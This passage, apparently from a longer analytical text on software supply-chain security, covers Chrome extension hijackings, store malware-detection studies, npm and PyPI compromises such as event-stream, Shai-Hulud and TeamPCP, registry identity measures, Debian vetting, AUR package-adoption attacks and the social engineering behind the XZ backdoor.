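Manifest V3, a new version of Chrome's requirements for extensions that Google released in November 2020, changed how ad blockers work. The extension gives Chrome a list of blocking rules and Chrome applies them, so the extension doesn't need to see which pages the user visits. But the rules are less flexible than the code they replace, and critics noted that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Raymond Hill, the developer of uBlock Origin, made uBlock Origin Lite for the new system. Google finished removing support for the old system in 2025, while Firefox continued to support it.

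Manifest V3 also requires an extension's package to include all its code. Before that, an extension could download new code from its publisher's server after the store had reviewed it. The change makes the store's review more useful, but a seemingly harmless extension with access to every page can still become harmful in its next update. If the update needs no new permissions, Chrome installs it without asking the user.

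### Sold and stolen extensions

Because updates install automatically, a popular extension is valuable to anyone who can take control of it. During the NoScript dispute, Palant wrote that the company KallOut had approached him about promoting its software. When he said he wouldn't harm the user experience, KallOut's representative asked whether he would sell Adblock Plus. KallOut's chief executive told other developers that its tactics were "completely fair".

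The Great Suspender was a free Chrome extension that saved memory by unloading inactive tabs. It had about two million users when its maintainer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in June 2020. That October, the new owner released a version that could run code from an outside server. Programmers noticed that the version in the store contained code missing from the public copy on GitHub and warned other users. Google did not remove the extension until February 2021.

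Public criticism had made Maone change course within days, but in this case months of it did not restrain the new owner, who was anonymous and had no legitimate income from the extension to lose. The seller also had little to lose, as the theory of selling a reputation predicts when the owner of a free program is tired of it. Manifest V3 forbids the technique the buyer used, but it does not forbid selling an extension to a new owner.

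An attacker can also take over an existing extension. On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses prevent data leaks, received an e-mail that appeared to come from Google and warned that Cyberhaven's Chrome extension had broken the store's rules. The link led to a genuine Google page, where the employee unwittingly gave the attackers' application permission to manage the extension. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this, because the employee had approved the request. The attackers uploaded a malicious version, which passed the store's review and was released. The extension had about 400,000 users, and the new version mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts. Cyberhaven found and removed it about a day later, and researchers then linked the attack to dozens of other extensions.

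### How much the stores catch

Two large studies of abuse in the Chrome Web Store seem at first to disagree about how well Google polices it. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), written by a team at Google, describes WebEval, the system that screened extensions for the store. WebEval examined each extension's code, ran the extension in a test browser, checked its developer's record and passed suspicious cases to human experts. Over three years it identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly a tenth of all those submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation.

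WebEval's reported detection rate is 96.5%. Like any such rate, it leaves out malicious extensions that nobody ever recognised. Fewer than 100 extensions, about 1% of the malicious ones, escaped immediate detection, but they did most of the damage, reaching more than 50 million users, or over half a million each on average. Most abuse made money from web traffic and tracking rather than bank theft, which users would have noticed.

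Hsu and her colleagues at Stanford and the German research centre CISPA had to work from outside Google. They used ChromeStats, a service that had copied the Chrome Web Store's listings daily since July 2020, to collect details of every extension listed until May 2023. They identified malware and policy violations from the reasons Google gave when it removed an extension. They also included 184 extensions that earlier research had found vulnerable to attack. They called the rest benign, meaning only that nobody had flagged them.

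Hsu and colleagues found that extensions Google removed for malware had been in the store for an average of 380 days since their last update. This is compatible with Google's figure of 25 minutes, because a daily crawl misses most extensions that Google catches within the hour. They therefore mostly measured extensions that got past the first check.

They describe the 380 days as a lower bound, since an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But an extension could have turned harmful after that update by fetching new code from a server. Their most extreme case, TeleApp, was removed for malware eight and a half years after its last update, and those dates don't show how long it was dangerous.

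They also checked whether users could tell the difference. The store lets users rate an extension from one to five stars.

| | Benign | Malware | Policy violation | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extensions | 226,762 | 10,426 | 15,404 | 184 |
| Median rating, if any | 5 | 4.997 | 5 | 4.571 |
| Share with no rating | 32% | 52% | 59% | 47% |
| Average number of users | 11,000 | 27,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
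| Median number of browser permissions | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The scores were almost useless as a warning. If anything, a missing rating was more informative. Among the benign and malware extensions in the table, about 7% of those without a rating were malware, compared with 3% of those with one. Even that difference may exist because Google removed the malware before many people had rated it. Fake reviews could have raised the scores, but the researchers doubt that they were common, since half of the harmful extensions had no reviews. The simpler explanation is that users rate what they can see, so they give a high rating to an extension that changes the wallpaper nicely even if it also records their browsing.

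Reputation might have worked better if Google had used it more. Developers with one malware extension had published almost five on average. Google had removed 1,041 of one account's extensions as malware, yet the account still had 434 in the store in May 2023. Google also overlooked copies. Nine screenshot extensions had identical background code, and Google removed three of them for policy violations on three dates between January and March 2023, although none had changed in between. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) finds that 86% of the extensions that broke the store's rules closely resembled ones Google had already vetted.

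Permissions were a better clue to malware than ratings, but publishers could adapt their requests. Malicious extensions seldom asked for access to all sites and instead listed many of Google's own addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the developers wanted to avoid the closer review that broad requests trigger. One group of 1,130 near-identical extensions accounts for part of this pattern.

The total of 280 million malware users calls for some caution because it counts a person once for each harmful extension, and because many of the extensions replaced the new-tab page, which is closer to adware than to password theft.

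Automated tools may not reliably detect malicious extensions any time soon. *Did I Vet You Before?* reports that antivirus engines recognised only 1% of the extensions that Google had labelled malware. In *It’s not Easy* (2025), machine-learning models were 98% accurate on extensions with known labels. On 35,462 newer extensions, the models helped to uncover 68 malicious ones that Google had missed, but they also flagged more than a thousand as likely malware, too many to trust without human checking. Malicious extensions change over time, so a model trained on old ones loses accuracy.

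### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Hijackings continued after Cyberhaven. In early 2025 GitLab, a software company, found that attackers had pushed malicious updates to 16 legitimate Chrome extensions with 3.2 million users. Some news outlets mistakenly included Adblock Plus among them, which *Adblock Plus is NOT one of the 16 hacked Chrome extensions* (Thomas, 2025) denied. Unlike shareware authors whose programs were wrongly listed in the Dirty Dozen, Adblock Plus could reach a large audience with its denial, and the outlets corrected their stories.

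Other publishers hid harmful code from the stores' reviewers. In June 2026 Microsoft removed 119 extensions from its Edge store. *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions* (Hale, 2026) reports that they hid malware in images and fonts, and that people had downloaded them 2.6 million times since 2021. Requiring publishers to bundle all their code does little good if reviewers don't recognize some of it as code.

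The next month, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, a tool with 1.6 million installations, after researchers reported it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*, writes that the extension was sending the domains users visited to an outside server.

In August the security company Socket described a campaign to steal passwords and cryptocurrency through browser extensions. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, found 18 of these extensions in Chrome's store and one in Edge's. The attackers had built 14 of them. They bought the other five from their developers, as Sakis Tech (2026) explains in *19 Chrome- und Edge-Erweiterungen mit Malware verseucht*, and added the harmful code in later updates. One of the five, which lets users copy text from pages that block copying, had about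 80,000 installations across the two browsers. The extensions also loaded more code after installation, which Manifest V3 was supposed to prevent.

The year's largest case by installations was much milder. In October researchers identified 319 Chrome extensions with a total of 13.4 million installations. The extensions sent users' searches through servers the operators controlled, but users whose searches still returned results had little reason to complain. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the motive as revenue. Jagpal and colleagues had found the same trade in web traffic more than a decade earlier.

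Google and Mozilla already prohibit most of this behaviour. Chrome's store requires each extension to have a single purpose, request the narrowest permissions it needs and contain readable code. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* still require extensions to get users to opt in to unexpected features, and accepting the permissions prompt at installation doesn't count as opting in. This rules out the adware companies' old defence that the user had clicked "I agree", but only when somebody catches the extension.

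Google has also added a technical safeguard against stolen accounts. A publisher can now have the store reject any update that isn't signed with the publisher's key. This could have stopped the Cyberhaven attackers, who had permission to upload files but would not have had the key. The safeguard does not stop a publisher from selling the key along with the extension.

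## The npm and PyPI package registries

The npm registry distributes JavaScript packages, and PyPI distributes Python packages. Anyone with an account can publish on either. A programmer who installs one package usually gets dozens more that she didn't choose, written by people she has never heard of.

### One command, eighty packages

When a programmer types `npm install express`, a tool that is also called npm downloads Express, a popular framework for building websites, and reads its list of dependencies, the other packages it needs. The tool then downloads those packages and their own dependencies, continuing until nothing is missing. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reported that installing Express brought in 47 other packages at the time.

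A dependency list often allows a range of versions, so the same install command may fetch newer code tomorrow. This helps both bug fixes and malicious releases spread quickly. Programmers can use a lock file to keep installing the same exact versions until someone updates the file.

Many packages also contain install scripts, which npm ran automatically until July 2026. Some packages need them, for example to compile code for the user's type of computer. A script ran with all the programmer's permissions, so it could read her files and send them anywhere. The rest of the package runs later as part of her program, with all of that program's permissions. Programmers' computers are attractive targets because they often hold credentials for a company's servers or for other packages.

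Zimmermann and colleagues mapped npm's 676,539 packages as of April 2018. They defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Each of the top five packages reached more than 134,000 others. Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers, the people with the right to publish them. If each maintainer independently had a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one of the 40 did would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

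These averages are rough. The paper gives about 230 for average reach and 80 for the average number of trusted packages, but by its own definitions the two must be equal because both count the same pairs. The 10,000 most popular packages each relied on only about 20 maintainers. The concentration of power is clearer, since 20 maintainers together could reach more than half of all packages.

### Left-pad: an author withdraws his work

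In March 2016 the messaging company Kik wanted the package name "kik", which belonged to the programmer Azer Koçulu. When the two couldn't agree, the company that ran npm gave the name to Kik, reasoning that most people who typed it would expect the messaging app. Koçulu responded on 22 March by removing that package and 272 others. One of them was left-pad, a few lines of code that pad text to a given length.

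Thousands of projects depended on left-pad, most of them indirectly. npm reported hundreds of failures a minute, starting shortly after 2:30 that afternoon. Within ten minutes, programmer Cameron Westland had published an identical package under the same name, which was now available. But his was version 1.0.0, and some projects required exactly 0.0.3, so npm restored the original from a backup. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

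Volunteers adopted the other 272 names about as quickly. Some uploaded empty packages just to keep the names away from anyone malicious, since whoever claimed left-pad's name could have run code on thousands of computers. The informal norm of helping out repaired the damage and kept it from getting much worse.

The company then limited authors' right to withdraw their work. Authors could remove a version on their own only in its first 24 hours, InfoQ (2016) reports. After that they had to ask npm's staff, who would refuse if other packages depended on it. Some users promptly published packages that depended on everything in the registry, so that nobody could remove anything. Other users reported them, and npm's *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) says all the authors npm contacted cooperated. Authors can now generally remove a version on their own for 72 hours, according to BTW Media.

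### Event-stream: a stranger takes over

Dominic Tarr wrote event-stream, a popular package for handling streams of data, but by 2018 he had not used it for years and earned nothing from it. A contributor known only as right9ctrl made several useful improvements and offered to maintain it, and Tarr handed it over. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* says that on 9 September the new maintainer added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which was later used to carry out the attack.

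The malicious code was encrypted, and the key was the description of one project, the Bitcoin wallet Copay, so the code did nothing in any other project. When Copay's developers built a release, the malicious code added code to the app that looked for users with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and stole their private keys. Copay later confirmed that it had shipped several infected versions.

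In October, a developer tried to trace an odd warning from another tool, which eventually led to the discovery. Snyk, a security company, credits Ayrton Sparling with reporting the strange dependency on 20 November, two and a half months after it appeared. npm's security team learned of it on 26 November and removed it. The team announced no new rule in its account of the incident, and it is hard to think of one that would have helped. Open source depends on tired authors handing their work to volunteers, and right9ctrl looked like a good one. Someone later used the same approach, with far more patience, to plant the XZ backdoor in Linux software.

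Event-stream did not have unusually wide reach either. Zimmermann and colleagues put its reach at 5,466 packages and found 1,165 other packages that reached at least as many.

### Colors and faker: an author sabotages his own packages

Marak Squires wrote colors, which colours text on a programmer's screen, and faker, which makes up names and addresses for testing. In November 2020 he announced that he would no longer do free work for large companies, and told them to pay him or take over the code. In January 2022 he published an empty version of faker and a version of colors that printed "LIBERTY" followed by an endless stream of garbled characters. Programmers downloaded colors more than 20 million times a week.

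Users noticed almost at once because the gibberish filled their screens. They included users of a development kit from Amazon, one of the large companies Squires had in mind. npm withdrew the sabotaged versions, GitHub suspended his account, and volunteers continued faker under a new name. Squires lost much of his standing as a maintainer, but he had no income from the packages to lose. Deterrence gives little protection against a maintainer who thinks his users have wronged him.

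The following month npm began requiring two-factor login from maintainers of its 100 most popular packages. It was responding to stolen accounts, and the requirement would not have hindered Squires, who was using his own. A lock file protected people from his new versions, at least until they updated it.

### Shai-Hulud: a worm steals accounts

In September 2025, attackers released a worm, or self-spreading program, called Shai-Hulud. It arrived in a new version of a legitimate package and ran from an install script. It searched the victim's computer for passwords and keys, including npm tokens, the stored credentials that let a program publish without anyone logging in. It could use a stolen token to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages, which then infected the computers of people who installed them.

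Outside programmers and security companies spotted the worm within about a day. GitHub, which has owned npm since 2020, learned of it on 14 September. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. A second wave followed in November.

Each infected package came from a real maintainer with a good record, so GitHub planned to make accounts harder to steal. It would allow only three ways to publish: manually with two-factor login, with a token that expired after seven days, or through a system called trusted publishing.

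### Proving who published

PyPI had begun this work earlier. It introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and made two-factor login compulsory on 1 January 2024. In July 2025, attackers set up a copy of PyPI's login page that could get past one-time codes from users' phones by passing everything they typed to the real site. Users with a security key were safe because the key works only at the site's real address. By the end of the year, more than 52% of active users had this safer kind of second factor, according to PyPI (2025).

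A server that builds and publishes software automatically can't confirm a login with a phone or security key, so developers gave these servers tokens, which often lasted for years. The Shai-Hulud worm searched for these tokens. According to Stephane Robert's blog, npm deleted all tokens of the oldest type on 9 December 2025. Some newer tokens still bypass two-factor login, and npm expects to stop them from publishing directly around January 2027.

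Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer first tells the registry which code repository and which automated process may publish the package. When that process runs, the build service gives it a signed statement identifying the process and where it comes from. The registry checks the statement against the maintainer's instructions and issues a short-lived credential, which will have expired if it leaks a week later.

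The same process can create a provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and which build produced a file. A programmer can then check that a package came from the project's public repository, which would expose an altered copy that a thief uploaded from their own computer. But the record is not evidence that the source code is safe. PyPI reports that just over 20% of files uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishing and 17% had a provenance record.

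PyPI also tries to make new identities harder to get by rejecting disposable e-mail addresses at registration. An earlier measure barred all Outlook and Hotmail addresses, which shut out honest newcomers along with spammers. Friedman and Resnick predicted this problem for any system that distrusts new names.

### TeamPCP

In 2026 a group called TeamPCP showed how much an attacker could do despite these measures. It got in through Trivy, a free scanner that companies use to look for security flaws in their software. The group stole a credential from Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, in late February (Otto, 2026, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*). Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the group released a malicious version of Trivy, which stole credentials from the build servers of the companies that ran it.

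One of the victims was LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models. Akamai reports that on 24 March the group used credentials apparently taken from LiteLLM's build system to publish two malicious versions on PyPI. Three days later it did the same to telnyx, a package for phone services. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM after 2 hours 32 minutes and telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes, according to PyPI figures repeated by lilMONSTER, a security consultancy. By then, the malicious LiteLLM versions had been downloaded 119,000 times. Between 40% and 50% of installations did not specify an exact version, so they could pick up the newest one.

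Neither project had adopted practices that could have kept TeamPCP out entirely. TanStack, which makes popular tools for web developers, had by contrast done nearly everything the registries recommended. All its maintainers used two-factor login, and it had moved to trusted publishing. An attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on 11 May. The attack was part of a wave known as "mini Shai-Hulud", which researchers have linked to TeamPCP.

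Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the TanStack attack to a proposed code change, which a build server ran automatically before anyone had accepted it. The proposed code planted files in a cache that the project's release process also used. When the release process next ran, code in the planted files read its short-lived publishing credential from the server's memory and used it immediately. The attacker did not steal a password or a stored token. The malicious packages had valid provenance because the record correctly identified the build that produced them, even though the attacker had compromised that build. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

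A researcher at the security company StepSecurity noticed the malware within 20 minutes. TanStack was partly lucky, because the malware had accidentally broken some tests. According to InfoQ (2026), the project acknowledged that it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

On 26 August Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and charged them with offences linked to TeamPCP. The US has also indicted the younger man, according to the Australian Computer Society. Investigators estimate that the campaign exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Researchers say they traced the alleged leader through a reused alias, an old school password and a picture of a cat. Oligo Security, another security company, dates the group's first attacks to 2020, years before the arrests.

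The arrests may deter people within reach of the Australian police, but probably not the North Korean hackers whom Amazon blames for other attacks on packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

### Turning off install scripts

Gooding (2026) writes in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that nearly every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran at installation. Version 12 of the npm tool, released on 8 July 2026, skips dependencies' install scripts unless the programmer has approved them. It also blocks dependencies that come from outside the registry.

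This is the first npm measure that limits what code can do instead of checking who published it. Some packages for processing images or storing passwords need a script to compile part of their code. Without approved scripts, these packages appear to install normally but fail when a program tries to use them. Approval also depends on the programmer's judgment, and the tool lists the command each script runs but not what the script does, such as whether it reads passwords or contacts a server.

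Less than a month later, on 4 August, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm using an install script. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it began with the stolen GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a widely used storage library. The attackers added their files to keyv's real source code and made a release, so this malware had valid provenance too. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), on a Russian Linux site, counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. Version 12 would have skipped the script by default, so the worm presumably spread mostly through machines with older versions.

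Attackers can also avoid install scripts. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes a September attack on npm and PyPI packages that give AI agents a memory. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a worm on both registries that month started only when someone ran the code normally. Turning off install scripts doesn't prevent this, because the package can still read the programmer's files when her program starts.

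### Letting someone else go first

A programmer can avoid many malicious releases by not installing newly published versions. Pnpm, a rival to the npm tool, has blocked versions less than 24 hours old by default since April 2026. The npm tool has had a similar setting since February, but it is off by default. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has waited three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes.

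How much this helps depends on how quickly someone notices the malware:

| Attack | Time until someone noticed or blocked it | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | 20 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| Event-stream, 2018 | About 72 days | No |
| MALFEX, 2023 to 2026 | Up to about three years | No |

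MALFEX was a campaign of eight malicious packages with 40,000 total downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) dates its start to August 2023. Fast detection seems to depend on a package's popularity, since many more people examine a new TanStack release than an obscure package. But an attack aimed at one target can stay hidden even in a popular package, as happened with event-stream.

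Like bulletin board users who followed Levitan's advice, programmers who wait to install new releases rely on someone else to find the problem. Waiting works better now because security companies examine releases within minutes, without having to become victims first. But if malware shows itself only when it runs on a real victim's computer, and everyone waits three days, nobody will discover it until the fourth. Waiting also delays fixes, which leaves flaws open for three more days, so most tools allow exceptions.

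In July 2026, PyPI closed one way around such waits by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before then, an attacker with a stolen publisher account could have added malware to an old version that users considered safe. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that staff had discussed a ban in January 2024, but some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI reconsidered the idea and checked its 15,000 most popular packages. Only 56 had added a file for the newest Python version more than 14 days after a release. PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method before the ban.

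Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, which maintainers can choose to turn on. A build server can then submit a new version, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login. This could have stopped the TanStack attack, since the attacker controlled the build but not a maintainer's second factor, provided that no maintainer approved the 84 unexpected versions by mistake.

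### How much malware there is

Estimates of the number of malicious packages vary widely. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that Sonatype, a company that sells protection against such packages, counted more than 454,600 new ones in 2025 across npm, PyPI and several other registries, or about 1,245 a day. Aguirre's *Open Source Supply Chain Threats* counts 1,228 on npm and PyPI in December 2025, or about 40 a day, with 89% of them on npm.

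Part of the difference comes from what each company counts. One account uploaded over 150,000 of the packages in Sonatype's report within days. Without them, Sonatype's figure falls to about 830 a day. GitHub says that npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contain malicious code, which is closer to Sonatype's figure than to Aguirre's. These counts are poor measures of harm, because one bad release of LiteLLM matters more than hundreds of thousands of packages that nobody installs.

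GitHub scans every new version on npm, and a person confirms each detection before the company acts. GitHub points out that automatic blocking would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers a day if the scanner wrongly flagged even 1% of uploads. Human review avoids this disruption but takes time. The scanner also misses some known malware. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four new releases got through in September 2026 with a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented.

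PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. This is impressive for a safety team of one full-time employee, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, plus volunteers and outsiders who send in reports. But these times are measured from when someone reports a package, so a package like those in MALFEX can be available for years and still count as handled within four hours.

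### Why identity came first

Most of the early measures on both registries protected publishers' identities:

| Measure | PyPI | npm | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory two-factor login | January 2024 | In stages from 2022 | Who can publish |
| Trusted publishing | April 2023 | July 2025 | Who can publish |
| Provenance records | November 2024 | 2023 | Where a file came from |
| Install scripts off by default | No; source packages can still run code | July 2026 | What code can do at installation |

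One reason is that a registry controls its own login page. It can require publishers to use a second factor by a certain date and block those who don't comply from publishing. But packages run on other people's computers, inside programs the registry's operators have never seen. To stop a package that colours text from reading a user's passwords, software on the user's computer would have to give each package its own permissions. Zimmermann and colleagues noted that JavaScript had no such separation.

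Limits on code also break things for honest users. A stricter login annoys a publisher for a few minutes, but turning off install scripts can stop a working program from running, and the people affected may not know which of their 80 packages needed a script. GitHub cites such incompatibility as a reason for moving gradually. Pnpm turned scripts off in January 2025, 18 months before npm, perhaps because it had fewer users to upset. Go and the PHP tool Composer never ran dependencies' scripts, so they never had to risk breaking programs by turning scripts off.

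Identity measures also suited the attacks that worried the registries most, in which someone hijacked a trustworthy maintainer's account. But the registries still rely on trusting publishers, and identity measures do not stop account holders who publish harmful code themselves. Both right9ctrl and Marak Squires would have passed a two-factor login.

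## Linux distributions and the XZ backdoor

On npm and PyPI, the people who write a package usually publish it too, but Linux distributions separate the two jobs. A distribution is an operating system that combines the Linux kernel with thousands of programs by outside authors, and its members decide which programs to include. In Debian, one of the oldest distributions, each program has a maintainer, who is often not its author. The maintainer takes the source code from the author's project, which packagers call "upstream", adapts it to Debian's rules and uploads it as a package. Most of these programs run without a sandbox.

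### Becoming a Debian developer

More than 1,000 people work on Debian. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* explains that its systems are used in several very important places, so the project verifies new members before letting them upload packages.

Newcomers to Debian start without the right to upload packages. They fix bugs, prepare a package and look for a sponsor, an existing developer who reviews it and uploads it for them. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, applicants for full membership have usually spent six months uploading their own packages under a more limited status. A developer who has worked with the applicant must also vouch for them in a signed e-mail.

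An application manager then checks the applicant's identity. Developers sign their uploads with a cryptographic key, and at least two existing developers must have confirmed that the key belongs to the applicant, normally after meeting in person. The applicant must also explain Debian's Social Contract, which sets out the project's duties to its users and free software, and apply its written procedures to concrete cases. The Debian Wiki says that Debian doesn't try to control what applicants think and accepts that they may write non-free software for an employer. But Debian ends the application of anyone who won't agree to its principles for their Debian work. After a skills test, Debian's account managers decide whether to accept the applicant, sometimes following a phone call.

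Friedman and Resnick's model suggests why this should work. The months of supervised labour are a form of dues, and meeting in person makes it hard for an expelled developer to return under a new name.

### What a maintainer can refuse

Kyle Keen, a maintainer for the distribution Arch Linux, thinks this arrangement explains why Linux users have had so little trouble with adware. A maintainer can tell a software company, "This is not good enough for our users", remove the offending part or, in extreme cases, drop the program. *The case against upstream packaging* (Keen, 2016) argues that companies know this and have therefore behaved well for 20 years.

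A Debian maintainer can remove an extra icon from a program for everyone who uses the distribution, whereas a Windows user who disliked the icon could only delete it or give up the program. In the deterrence condition, this raises both the chance of getting caught and the income at stake, because one attentive maintainer acts for all the users.

Keen's history is hard to test, however. Far fewer people used Linux than Windows on their desktops, so adware companies had less to gain there. Many developers of Linux programs also did not plan to make money from them, and anyone could publish a cleaned-up copy of an open-source program without a distribution's help.

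Maintainers and developers can also disagree about what users want. In 2024 a Debian maintainer shipped the password manager KeePassXC without its browser integration and moved the complete version to a separate package. Fewer features give attackers less to exploit, but KeePassXC's developers objected. In *The KeePassXC kerfuffle* (2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argued that the developers themselves had provided the reduced configuration. Another replied that it was meant for people with special uses, who would know not to complain to the developers about a missing browser button.

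A sandbox can probably do only part of a maintainer's job. The blog post *Sandboxing does not make people ethical* says that sandboxes work well against honest mistakes, but that whether an app uses a permission only for the reason the user expects is undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer the question for every program. A weather app with permission to use the network, for example, can do more with it than fetch the forecast.

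This exaggerates the practical problem, since a sandbox can keep a weather app away from the user's contacts without predicting everything the app will do. But the app has to send the user's location somewhere, and a sandbox can't control what happens to the data after that, as with a grammar checker in Chrome. A maintainer can't see inside the publisher's servers either, but she could notice that the app sends an exact position every minute when a forecast needs only the nearest town, and change the code to send less.

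That assumes she reads the code. If a program has 100,000 lines and she can check 200 an hour, reading it once would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and then the next version would arrive. Volunteers don't have that much time, and even paid packagers fall behind on smaller tasks. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Bug-monitoring expectations and Fedora GNOME packages* that for years, people who reported bugs in Fedora's packages of the GNOME desktop got an automatic reply saying the reports were not actively monitored. Fedora's steering committee discussed this in April 2026 and had so far only changed the wording of the reply.

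Relying on packagers also delays improvements. In the LWN discussion of Keen's argument, a developer of the painting program Krita complained that the latest version of Ubuntu included a copy of Krita that lacked about a thousand bug fixes. The developer needed only five minutes per release to publish directly to users through Ubuntu's newer Snap format.

### The Arch User Repository

Arch Linux's own packagers maintain its official repositories, but anyone with an account can publish to the Arch User Repository (AUR). The AUR holds short build scripts that fetch a program from elsewhere and turn it into a package on the user's computer. Users are supposed to read each script before running it. Many instead use tools called helpers, which find, build and update AUR packages for them.

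Maintainers who no longer want to look after an AUR package can mark it as orphaned. As Linuxiac's *Arch Linux Disables AUR Package Adoption Amid Malicious Takeovers* explains, any other registered user can then adopt it and change its build script. The package keeps its name, history and users' trust, so an attacker can get a respected name without stealing or buying one.

In 2018 a user called xeactor adopted acroread, an orphaned AUR package for Adobe's PDF reader. *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository* (Corbet, 2018) reports that xeactor added a command that downloaded and ran a script from an outside site. CNCF TAG Security's *acroread package compromised in AUR* records that the account was suspended and the change undone, but adoption remained open to everyone.

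In 2025 attackers used browser packages to spread a program that gave them remote control of victims' computers. A user asked on Arch's forum whether the team had published anything about such incidents, and one reply described the AUR as "random stuff I found on the internet" (*Any team notes about malware incidents?*, 2025). The reply's writer blamed helpers for making the AUR look like part of the official system. Reading a build script is far more realistic than reading a whole program, but the informal norm that every user should read it is weak when a popular tool makes that step so easy to skip.

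In June 2026, attackers used the adoption trick again on a much larger scale. They adopted orphaned packages and changed the build scripts to install a malicious npm package that stole credentials. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the attackers left the programs intact and imitated a trusted maintainer's account without breaking into it. Researchers estimated that the attack affected around 1,500 packages, while *Third wave of attacks on the AUR* says Arch removed more than 1,900. It's FOSS reports that Nicolas Boichat found one better-hidden batch by running a small AI model on his own computer.

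Arch stopped accepting new accounts on 15 June. It reopened registration on 13 July with restrictions that FOSS Force's *New Attack Puts Arch’s AUR Into Lockdown… Again* (2026) describes as minor and apparently ineffective. Attackers were soon adopting packages again. Arch disabled adoption on 30 July and halted all uploads a few days later.

By October people could upload again, and an attacker published packages with names like "yyay" to catch users who mistyped "yay", a popular helper. The installation script ran with full control of the computer. *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an AUR maintainer banned the account and deleted its packages less than an hour after a user warned about them. Limits on adoption would not have prevented this attack, because the packages were new.

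The June attack did not affect Arch's official repositories. Their programs run on the same operating system and can read a user's files just as freely, so the difference probably comes from who may publish. Running the AUR the same way would be hard because Arch's packagers would have to vet about 100,000 packages. The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers’ secrets* reports that roughly 13,000 of them are orphaned.

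During the June attack, a subscriber to Arch's mailing list suggested making new accounts wait 24 hours before submitting a package and seven days before adopting one. The subscriber admitted that this wouldn't stop an attacker willing to wait a week, but the person behind the XZ backdoor had waited more than two years.

### A helpful stranger

XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools that many Linux programs depend on. Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with others in the 2000s, maintained the software in his spare time. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, uses public messages to reconstruct how Collin came to share control of it.

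In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More useful contributions followed. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was taking too long to accept Jia Tan's work, though Collin had already accepted four of the changes. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar told him he was choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy, then asked why Collin didn't hand the project to someone else.

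Many of the e-mail addresses behind this pressure have never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably invented, though Collin could not have known that. Jia Tan had been helping him for months, and by the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by December 2022, published a release in March 2023 and gained control of the project's website in January 2024.

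On 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added the backdoor. It interfered with OpenSSH, the program many administrators use to log in to servers remotely, so that the backdoor's owner could run commands on a server without logging in. Most of the code was in files that looked like test data. The part that activated it was in the release archives that distributions download, but not in the public source repository.

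Jia Tan still needed distributions to ship the new version, and asked a Fedora packager to include it. Someone using the name Hans Jansen, who had not been seen since contributing to XZ nine months earlier, asked Debian to move to the latest release. Debian did so two days later, on 27 March.

### Half a second

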